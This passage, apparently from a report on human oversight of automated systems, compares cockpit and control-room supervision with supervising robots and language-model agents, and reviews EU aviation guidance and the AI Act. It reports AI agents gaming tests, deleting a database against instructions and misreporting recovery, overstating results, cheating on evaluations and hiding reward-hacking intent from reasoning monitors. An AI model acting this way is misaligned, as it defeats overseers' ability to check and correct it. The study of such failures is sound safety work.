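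The opposite problem is a takeover that nobody notices. If the backup corrects each error smoothly and hands control back, the robot appears to drive well while its learned controller gets worse. This is another form of masking, in which the sign of decline is more frequent takeovers rather than greater control effort. A display of the number of takeovers would let the supervisor notice a rise from two a day to twenty. The supervisor would also need to see which controller is acting, which limit was reached and when the backup will hand control back. These suggestions rest on evidence from cockpits, since direct studies of how supervisors experience such takeovers are hard to find.

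Intervening can also do harm. The blood-vessel robot can pull its wire back when the predicted risk stays high, but its developers caution that they have not shown this to be safe or beneficial. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI supervisor called Astra, which watched a learned robot controller and could step in. With Astra, the controller completed at least 35 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but it failed 11 that it had completed alone. Astra had intervened in all 11. Some of these gains and losses may be due to chance, since the same robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But in three of the 11 scenes, Astra's corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second try. In another case, possibly after a false alarm about a stall, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

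## Supervising software agents built on language models

A software agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Its supervisor learns what happened mostly from text, much of it written by the agent. The supervisor has less to look at than someone supervising a towel-folding robot, who can check a doubtful monitor by looking at whether the towel is folded.

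Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair the program that converts the heated tank's thermometer signal into degrees. An automatic test of the program keeps failing. The agent edits the test to accept any temperature, leaves the conversion as it was, and reports that all tests pass. The report is true, but the tank will still run at the wrong temperature.

| Evidence | What it contains | How the edited test appears |
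|---|---|---|
| Approval request | The next action, before it happens | A routine request to edit a file |
| Log of actions | Every command and the computer's response | One entry among hundreds |
| Written reasoning | Text the model produces before it acts | Possibly a plan to change the test, possibly nothing |
| Final report | The agent's summary of its work | "All tests pass" |

Only the computer's responses in the log come from outside the agent. They are also the evidence that takes longest to read.

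### Approving actions one at a time

Coding agents differ in when they ask for permission. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code in its default mode asks before every action. Codex acts freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and asks only when an action would reach beyond it. Devin asks the user to approve a whole plan and later the finished code.

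An agent that asks for approval before every action can produce hundreds of requests in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). At 20 seconds each, 200 requests take more than an hour to review. If one of them is harmful, a user who approves them all unread is still right 199 times. Experience therefore tends to teach users to approve requests without reading them, just as it teaches people to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false.

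The same paper examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information for the user (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Since the reports all describe mishandling, they can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

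Earlier research on phone permissions found that people often approve requests they do not understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains why a coding agent's requests are even harder to judge. The agent chooses its commands as it works, so the developer has to work out both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent actions, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secret keys and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to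 chance. A careful code reviewer can therefore still miss an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as reading a password file.

Developers who knew about the risks also tended to review agents' actions less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to check the agents' requests less closely. Those who read diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, tended to check more closely and were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

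These answers are self-reported, and the respondents were recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site. Approving requests without reading them may also have been reasonable in some cases, because 53% of the developers restricted what their agents could reach, and an unread request risks little in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable.

Usage records suggest that experienced people supervise differently. Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch the work and step in when needed. This is closer to how a pilot supervises an autopilot, and it depends on the person noticing trouble without a prompt.

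### Early signs in recorded sessions

In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked it to (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. An agent can drift from a task through steps that each look acceptable, so a developer who judges requests one by one may approve them all.

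An agent's earlier mistakes are another clue. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded session in which an agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, even though its own search had already found the right one. It later reported that a set-up step was missing from a file it had inspected, but the step was there. The failed read produced an error message in the log, while a supervisor would have had to open the file to catch the false report.

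The researchers asked whether mistakes like the first help to predict mistakes like the second. In a simplified form, their model of the error rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

where μ is the ordinary rate, tᵢ are the times of earlier errors, α is how much each one raises the rate, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With an ordinary rate of one error an hour, an α of three an hour and a τ of ten minutes, the rate jumps to four an hour after an error. It falls to about 2.1 after ten minutes and 1.15 after half an hour. The full model also distinguishes wrong actions from false statements and lets each raise the rate of the other.

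A model with memory was fitted to coding sessions from five software projects and tested on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 errors. It predicted the timing of errors better than a model without memory. On average, it gave roughly a fifth more probability to each error that occurred, a useful but modest gain. A second set of 950 recorded runs on other tasks also favoured the model with memory.

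Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and their error labels are provisional. The errors may cluster because a false statement stays in the text the agent works from and misleads it later, or because some tasks are hard and produce many unrelated errors. Either way, a supervisor has reason to check more closely after an error, but correcting the first error prevents later ones only if the first explanation is right. The researchers also found the errors by reviewing sessions afterwards, and a supervisor at work would have noticed some of them late or not at all.

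### Reports that overstate success

Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 41% often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. How far such a claim can mislead depends on how often the agent fails. If it always reports success when it has succeeded, the earlier formula for the share of true alarms becomes

P(success | reported success) = s / (s + (1 − s)q)

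where s is the share of tasks it completes and q is the share of failed tasks that it reports as successes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of s for agents working alone inside the company. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI did not publish a value for q, so the table uses two assumed values.

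| Tasks completed | Reports of success that are true, q = 10% | Reports of success that are true, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 97% | 88% |
| 46% | 89% | 63% |
| 25% | 77% | 40% |

The same wording in an agent's reports deserves different amounts of trust for different kinds of work. A developer who learned to rely on an agent's reports while it monitored training runs would be badly misled by relying on them when it wrote serving code.

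A false report can also lead the supervisor to the wrong remedy. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had earlier fabricated data and test results. Yan and colleagues recount that after the deletion it wrongly told the user that recovery was impossible. The user could see the deletion, but anyone who believed the agent would have had no reason to try restoring the data.

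Overstatement also appears in longer and more specialised work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a way of training language models that matched a recent human invention the agents had never seen. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and one using Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch could measure the exaggeration because it already had the human result to compare with, a comparison that is unavailable to someone who gives an agent a new research question.

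A heavily hedged report can be as unhelpful as a confident one. In another study, agents spent up to six days, with a budget of $3,000, trying to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The paper's authors then reviewed the agents' work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. One reviewer found the writing so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. The agents had also run their drafts past several automatic reviewers, given most weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

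*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' own account, adds that the agents tended to answer criticism by adding caveats, and that the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The logs contained the evidence, but few supervisors could spend that long on two pieces of work.

Even professional evaluators struggle to decide what counts as success. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by the hours a person would need to complete it, and it tried to find the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 when it counted them as successes.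 METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. A supervisor who checks only whether the final tests pass is in effect counting cheating as success.

### Training for human approval

Some misleading answers come from the way developers train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes approved kinds of answer more likely. The model's average approval is

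A = ca + (1 − c)b

where c is the share of its answers that are correct, and a and b are the chances that a judge approves a correct and a wrong answer.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Average approval is then 65%. If the model learns to give correct answers 75% of the time, approval rises to 77.5%. Approval also rises to 77.5% if accuracy stays at 50% but wrong answers become convincing enough for judges to approve 65% of them, so training on average approval rewards either change equally.

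*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people had a few minutes to judge language models' answers to questions about a long text, or programs the models had written. After training on human approval, the models convinced judges more often without becoming more accurate. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the wrong programs passed the few tests that judges thought to run, and they were harder to read than programs written before the training.

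The models were small by today's standards, and the judges had little time. More time or better tools would lower b, but developers who supervise agents are often short of both. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

Developers have since trained coding models more and more on automatic tests, whose results don't depend on how persuasively a model writes. But a model can learn to pass a test without doing the task, as the agent with the thermometer program did. Researchers call this reward hacking. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, which Buntz quotes, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and fabricated research results.

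### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can warn the supervisor of problems that do not appear in the request or the final report. For example, an agent may write that it will edit a test instead of fixing the code because the fix is too difficult.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI measured how much it helps to read a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). While training an advanced model on coding tasks, OpenAI used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for reward hacking. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

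A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to test questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. But the hints were easy to use without any explanation. A long task requires the model to work through intermediate steps, which its written reasoning is more likely to contain.

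Training can also remove the warning from a model's written reasoning. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for revealing an intention to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down the intention. Google later produced a similar effect by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them.

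Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
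| Total | 100 | 126 |

Somebody tracking the vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. Hidden cheating had in fact roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run that did not train any product. But in a comparable run where the grading process no longer received the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. How useful the reasoning is to supervisors therefore depends on a training decision they cannot see.

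The value of a model's readable reasoning as evidence can also differ from task to task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) summarises Google's tests as showing that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Readable reasoning is therefore better evidence about difficult work than about a simple act such as deleting a file.

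Even complete and candid reasoning would not reveal every failure. The agent that overlooked the set-up step would presumably have written in its reasoning that the step was missing, because it believed this. Reasoning helps most when the agent knows it has taken a shortcut. An honest mistake looks the same in the reasoning as in the report, so the supervisor has to check the file to find it.

### Monitors of reasoning and internal activity

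Few people can read everything an agent writes. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could focus on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses.

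An automatic monitor can direct attention in this way by reading an agent's reasoning and actions and flagging the suspicious ones. It can also review logs over a longer period. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks and then change the system. Systemic oversight requires someone to keep and examine the logs, and only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

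Other monitors bypass the text and use the model's internal activity, as some of the robot monitors do. The simplest is a probe, which calculates a score

s = w · h + b

from the list of numbers h that the network computes at some point while producing an answer. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by giving the probe examples of honest and dishonest answers. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in staged situations, including one where the model hid insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. They still judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

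Like other detectors of rare events, a probe would mostly give false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in 11 is true. A probe trained on lies may also fail to respond when an agent mistakenly reports that it has finished, which is probably a more common problem for developers than deception.

A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translation was proving workable. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs on models in use, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Supervisors also have to decide whether to believe a translation, though it has the advantage that the agent did not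 write it for them.

In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. The company had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders may therefore overrate monitoring when they judge it by what companies publish.

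Good monitors could also leave people less able to check agents for themselves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much checking practice to pay for. In its numerical example, the organisation with the best automatic checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first stops. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures are calculated from the model's assumptions, not measured. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has stopped, so an unnoticed failure would be worse.

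The closest real-world evidence they cite comes from medicine. After several centres introduced AI assistance for finding growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so it could not separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients.

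## Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Much of the evidence about how supervisors miss failures comes from cockpits, where trained crews watch controllers that follow written rules. Researchers disagree about how far this evidence applies to learned controllers and software agents.

Dekker and Woods think the comparison applies very widely. They expect the danger they describe in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* to grow wherever machines gain authority. They add that people who build AI also tend to define the system too narrowly, leaving out the sensors and the supervisor. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, call the autopilot a "valuable reference" for designing AI because it moved pilots from handling the controls to setting limits. But they also warn that direct supervision of autonomous systems is impossible, because these systems act faster than people can react and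 often for reasons people cannot follow.

Gaube and colleagues build on research from aviation and nuclear power but argue that the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI require new forms of oversight. They especially criticize arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Aviation has had this problem too. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses accidents with automated systems as cautionary tales for AI. The title refers to operators who take the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

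Both sides can be right, because some findings depend on features of aircraft and others on how people pay attention.

### No complete list of failures

An aircraft maker divides each requirement for the whole aircraft into requirements for its parts and software, and tests them. It also lists the ways those parts can fail and writes alerts and checklists for those failures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that dividing requirements this way may not fully describe a system that learns from data. A network that learned to run the heated tank, for example, has no written valve rule to list or test. In a 2024 concept paper giving guidance on machine learning, EASA warned of "as yet unknown" failure modes that users may not be trained to recognise.

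Lists of possible failures offer less protection than they seem to. Boeing's list for the 737 MAX included unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but not how that movement would look to pilots when several other alerts were active. An incomplete list is still better than none. The crew flying from Denpasar landed safely with the help of a checklist written for a different cause of the same movement. Boeing could also find the faulty rule afterwards and change it, whereas retraining a neural network may remove one bad response without showing which similar ones remain.

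Remedies that don't require anyone to know the cause of a failure in advance are the most likely to carry over. Displays built around physical limits helped nuclear operators when no procedure existed, and varied practice helped pilots land with a combination of failures they had never seen. An alert that names a cause is much harder to design for a learned controller.

Supervisors can at least estimate how incomplete their list is. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a method for this kind of problem during wartime codebreaking:

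P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of failures recorded. With 200 recorded failures and 30 kinds seen once, that chance is about 15%. The estimate assumes that failures keep coming from the same source, so the counts have to start again when somebody replaces the model.

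### Evidence that the controller can change

A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check it against the other pilot's display, the standby instruments or the horizon, but someone supervising a software agent may have only the agent's own report.

Some of this difference comes from how people set up the work. Cockpit and control room instruments are not always independent, as the light at Three Mile Island showed, and a developer can get independent evidence about an agent's program by running it. But the agent that edited the thermometer test changed the instrument its supervisor was relying on, whereas an autopilot acting on a wrong altitude cannot alter the altimeter.

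Suppose an agent's report and a separate test each miss 10% of the agent's failures. If their misses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. If the agent can edit the test, or if the supervisor learns the result from the agent's summary, up to 10% may get past both, even though the supervisor still appears to have two checks.

Gan and Gan recommend that organisations work out what independent evidence remains when they lose their usual way of checking. The lesson from Texas City and Ohio is that a supervisor needs a second reading from a source that does not share the fault. This also applies to agents, but the agent must not have permission to alter that source. For the thermometer program, the source could be a protected copy of the test or a glass thermometer in the tank.

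### Controllers trained against their judges

Unlike autopilots, language models often learn from people's approval, which can make their wrong answers more convincing. Training can weaken an automatic monitor in a similar way.

Suppose a learned controller makes 100 errors a month and its monitor catches 90 of them. The developers then train the controller to avoid the errors the monitor catches. Those errors fall by 95%, to 4.5 a month, but the 10 that the monitor misses remain. The controller now makes only 14.5 errors a month, but the monitor catches just 31% of them. A supervisor who still assumes the monitor catches 90% will be too confident that nothing is wrong when there is no alert.

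Aircraft makers also revise their designs until test pilots and regulators accept them, which creates a weaker form of the pressure on controllers trained on human judgments. Training searches more thoroughly because it can make millions of small adjustments, some of which may exploit weaknesses in the judge that nobody knew about. Not all learned controllers have this problem. A network that learns to run a distillation column from temperatures and flows has no human judge, though it can still exploit a badly chosen reward.

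Findings about people still apply despite this difference. There is no reason to expect a supervisor to pay more attention to frequent false alarms just because a network produced them. Detection rates measured with a machine that does not change are less safe to reuse, because further training can change which failures remain. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only for measurement.

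### One supervisor and many copies

Two trained pilots watch one airliner and check each other's work. Under EASA's guidance, if an AI system replaces one of the pilots, cross-checking must remain at least as effective. With software agents, one person may watch dozens of copies of the same model, all with the same flaws.

Suppose somebody supervises 100 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the supervisor faces one about every ten days, and five or more on the same day less than once in ten million days. If a shared flaw instead makes all the agents fail on the same days, all 100 fail together about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. Both cases average 0.1 failures a day, so a supervisor who knows only the average cannot tell how many people will be needed to handle the failures on a bad day.

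Aviation has shared flaws too. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, and three pilots in one cockpit missed the falling speed on Turkish Airlines 1951. But each MAX had its own crew, and regulators could ground the rest of the fleet. Research on alarm floods and the formula for failures that two safety devices share are better guides to cases with many agents. Waymo's cars are an example of how quickly requests can pile up when one event affects a whole fleet.

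Using copies of one agent also has an advantage, because a supervisor who recognises a flaw in one copy can stop the others before they reach the same situation. Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing oversight between people who see different evidence, including specialists who review borderline cases. Such a group may be less likely than two pilots to misunderstand a situation in the same way, but it will usually respond more slowly.

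### From fractions of a second to weeks

Cockpit emergencies usually leave a crew between a few seconds and several minutes to respond. Software can do damage much faster. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the company about $460 million in 45 minutes. At the other extreme, an agent may introduce a mistake into a program that nobody uses for weeks.

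This changes which remedies can work, although noticing, diagnosing and choosing an action must still take less time than the failure allows. No display helps with an action that causes harm in a tenth of a second, so the protection has to be in place beforehand, such as a limit on what the agent can reach. When a mistake takes weeks to cause harm, the supervisor has plenty of time but may have no reason to look. Slow faults in industrial plants raise the same difficulty, and periodic checks are a better model for it than research on drivers taking the wheel.

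Software can also be designed to give its supervisor time to diagnose a fault, whereas a flight crew can't stop in mid-air to do so. If an agent's deletions go into a holding area for 24 hours, its supervisor has a day to notice a bad one. Payments and messages are harder to delay, but when people respond too slowly, designers can sometimes give them more time instead of trying to make them faster.

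### Models that change before people know them

A pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for years, and regulators review changes to it. AI developers replace models much more often. EASA notes that systems can be sensitive to model updates, and Gaube and colleagues list short development cycles among the reasons AI is difficult to oversee.

Consider a developer who gives an agent five tasks each working day and gets a new model every two months. That is about 200 tasks per model. If a particular error occurs once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing it even once is

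1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Most developers in this position would not encounter the error before the next model arrived, and the next model might have a different one. They therefore cannot build up the experience that a veteran operator uses to judge when to be suspicious. A company can pool records from thousands of users, but a warning in a shared list is a weaker reminder than a mistake the developer has made personally.

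Aircraft can also change in confusing ways. The 737 MAX looked familiar to pilots of earlier 737s, but pulling back on the control column no longer stopped every automatic trim movement. This suggests that the most troublesome updates may be those that leave the interface looking the same. Findings about labels and misplaced expectations therefore still apply, but thresholds and failure rates worked out for one model need rechecking for the next.

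### Recorders and incident reports

Investigators could reconstruct most of the accidents described here because aircraft carry flight recorders. Aviation also encourages people to report events that ended safely. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

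Recording should be easier for software agents than for aircraft, since a computer can store every command. But few developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported keeping or auditing such logs. In its guidance, EASA asks companies to log failures, analyse events in service and give users a way to report problems.

Aviation's confidential reporting channel is harder to copy. The EU's AI Act makes companies responsible for reporting serious incidents, but an employee who approved a harmful action without reading it has little reason to admit it, although such reports could show which requests people misjudge. Aviation's system also has gaps, because people who are protected from punishment may still not recognise an event as worth reporting. Before the Amsterdam crash, for example, false radio heights went unreported.

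### Are control rooms a closer comparison?

Plant operators share several working conditions with people who supervise agents. The table compares typical cases.

| | Airline cockpit | Plant control room | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Fractions of a second to weeks |
| Machines and supervisors | Two pilots, one aircraft | One operator, many control loops | One person, one agent or many |
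| Evidence beyond the main display | Outside view, motion, standby instruments | Workers outside, comparison of flows | Logs, separate tests, the finished work |
| Changes to the controller | Slow, with regulatory review | Gradual, one plant at a time | New model every few months |
| Stopping safely | Only after landing | Usually possible, with some risk | Often possible |

The supervisor of an agent is probably more like the board operator at Texas City than like any pilot. The operator saw the process only through screens, and a false reading matched what he expected. Control rooms are also a better comparison than cockpits for a fleet of robots or driverless taxis, where trouble can spread from one machine to many. A driver supervising a car has more in common with a pilot, because both can look outside and may have only seconds to act.

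The comparison with plants is weakest when it comes to checking results. An operator can test readings against physical laws, but a supervisor has no such laws for checking whether a research report is correct. Some agent work has partial equivalents. Accounts must balance, for example, but balanced accounts can still be false. Plant controllers have also not learned to persuade their operators, so neither aviation nor the plant industry offers much experience with that problem.

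Nuclear power offers a model for keeping supervisors in practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an annual test and practise specified abnormal events. The corresponding rule for airline pilots requires three take-offs and landings in 90 days. Pilots have simulator checks as well, but their rule sets a minimum number of manoeuvres, whereas the reactor rule sets a minimum amount of time spent supervising. Most people who supervise software agents have no comparable requirement.

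### What European aviation guidance asks

As of late 2026, European aviation has guidance and draft specifications for learned systems, but the general rules are not yet final. EASA divides AI into four levels. Level 0 systems process information without interacting directly with users, and Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention.

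Under the 2024 concept paper, which covers Levels 1 and 2, a system should be able to diagnose its own failure and tell the user what went wrong, why, and how this affects its output. It should also propose a solution and help the user carry it out. This resembles the diagnostic systems that the NTSB wanted after the 737 MAX accidents, but it is difficult for a learned controller, because a network that gives a wrong output with high confidence has not detected a failure to diagnose.

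EASA partly allows for this. Where developers cannot explain or verify a learned component well enough, its paper suggests a separate monitor of the component's output and a conventional backup. It also suggests letting users switch the function off if its errors distract them. These measures are more realistic than complete self-diagnosis because they do not depend on the network detecting its own errors. The paper also mentions licensing AI agents, which would treat them a little more like pilots.

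EASA adds in its September 2026 summary that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and proposes that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That question addresses the weakness in Boeing's assumptions about the MAX, provided that regulators ask for evidence and not just an assurance.

EASA reports that it already applies the guidance in its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements specific to one project. On 10 November 2025, the agency published draft specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to the proposal's page. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to put the framework into the rules for each part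 of aviation. EASA's September list of recent work did not include this second proposal.

A further draft concept paper appeared in June 2026, and consultation closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 operations in which the user may be remote or absent. If nobody is watching, protection depends entirely on the monitor and backup, even when a person would easily recognise the failure.

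### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
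- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The article comes close to requiring that failures be recognisable, but it sets no standard for how many a supervisor should catch or how soon. Its item on over-reliance is the least convincing. The concern is justified, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* links over-reliance to harms ranging from false accusations to deaths, but Gan and Gan cite evidence that training and instructions have not prevented it. They also point out that the Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

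The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, before anyone acts on it. This is close to the way two pilots cross-check each other, although the Act allows exceptions for policing and border control. It has no general rule that two people must check an AI system's actions.

None of these requirements applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the uses with the earlier date, so the article could apply to some plant control rooms first. An ordinary coding agent is generally outside these categories unless someone uses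 it for a high-risk purpose.

Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Industrial machinery will also get its own rules, which must reflect the same requirements by August 2028.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that replaces its model every few months could lose that exemption quickly if authorities treat a new model as a significant change.
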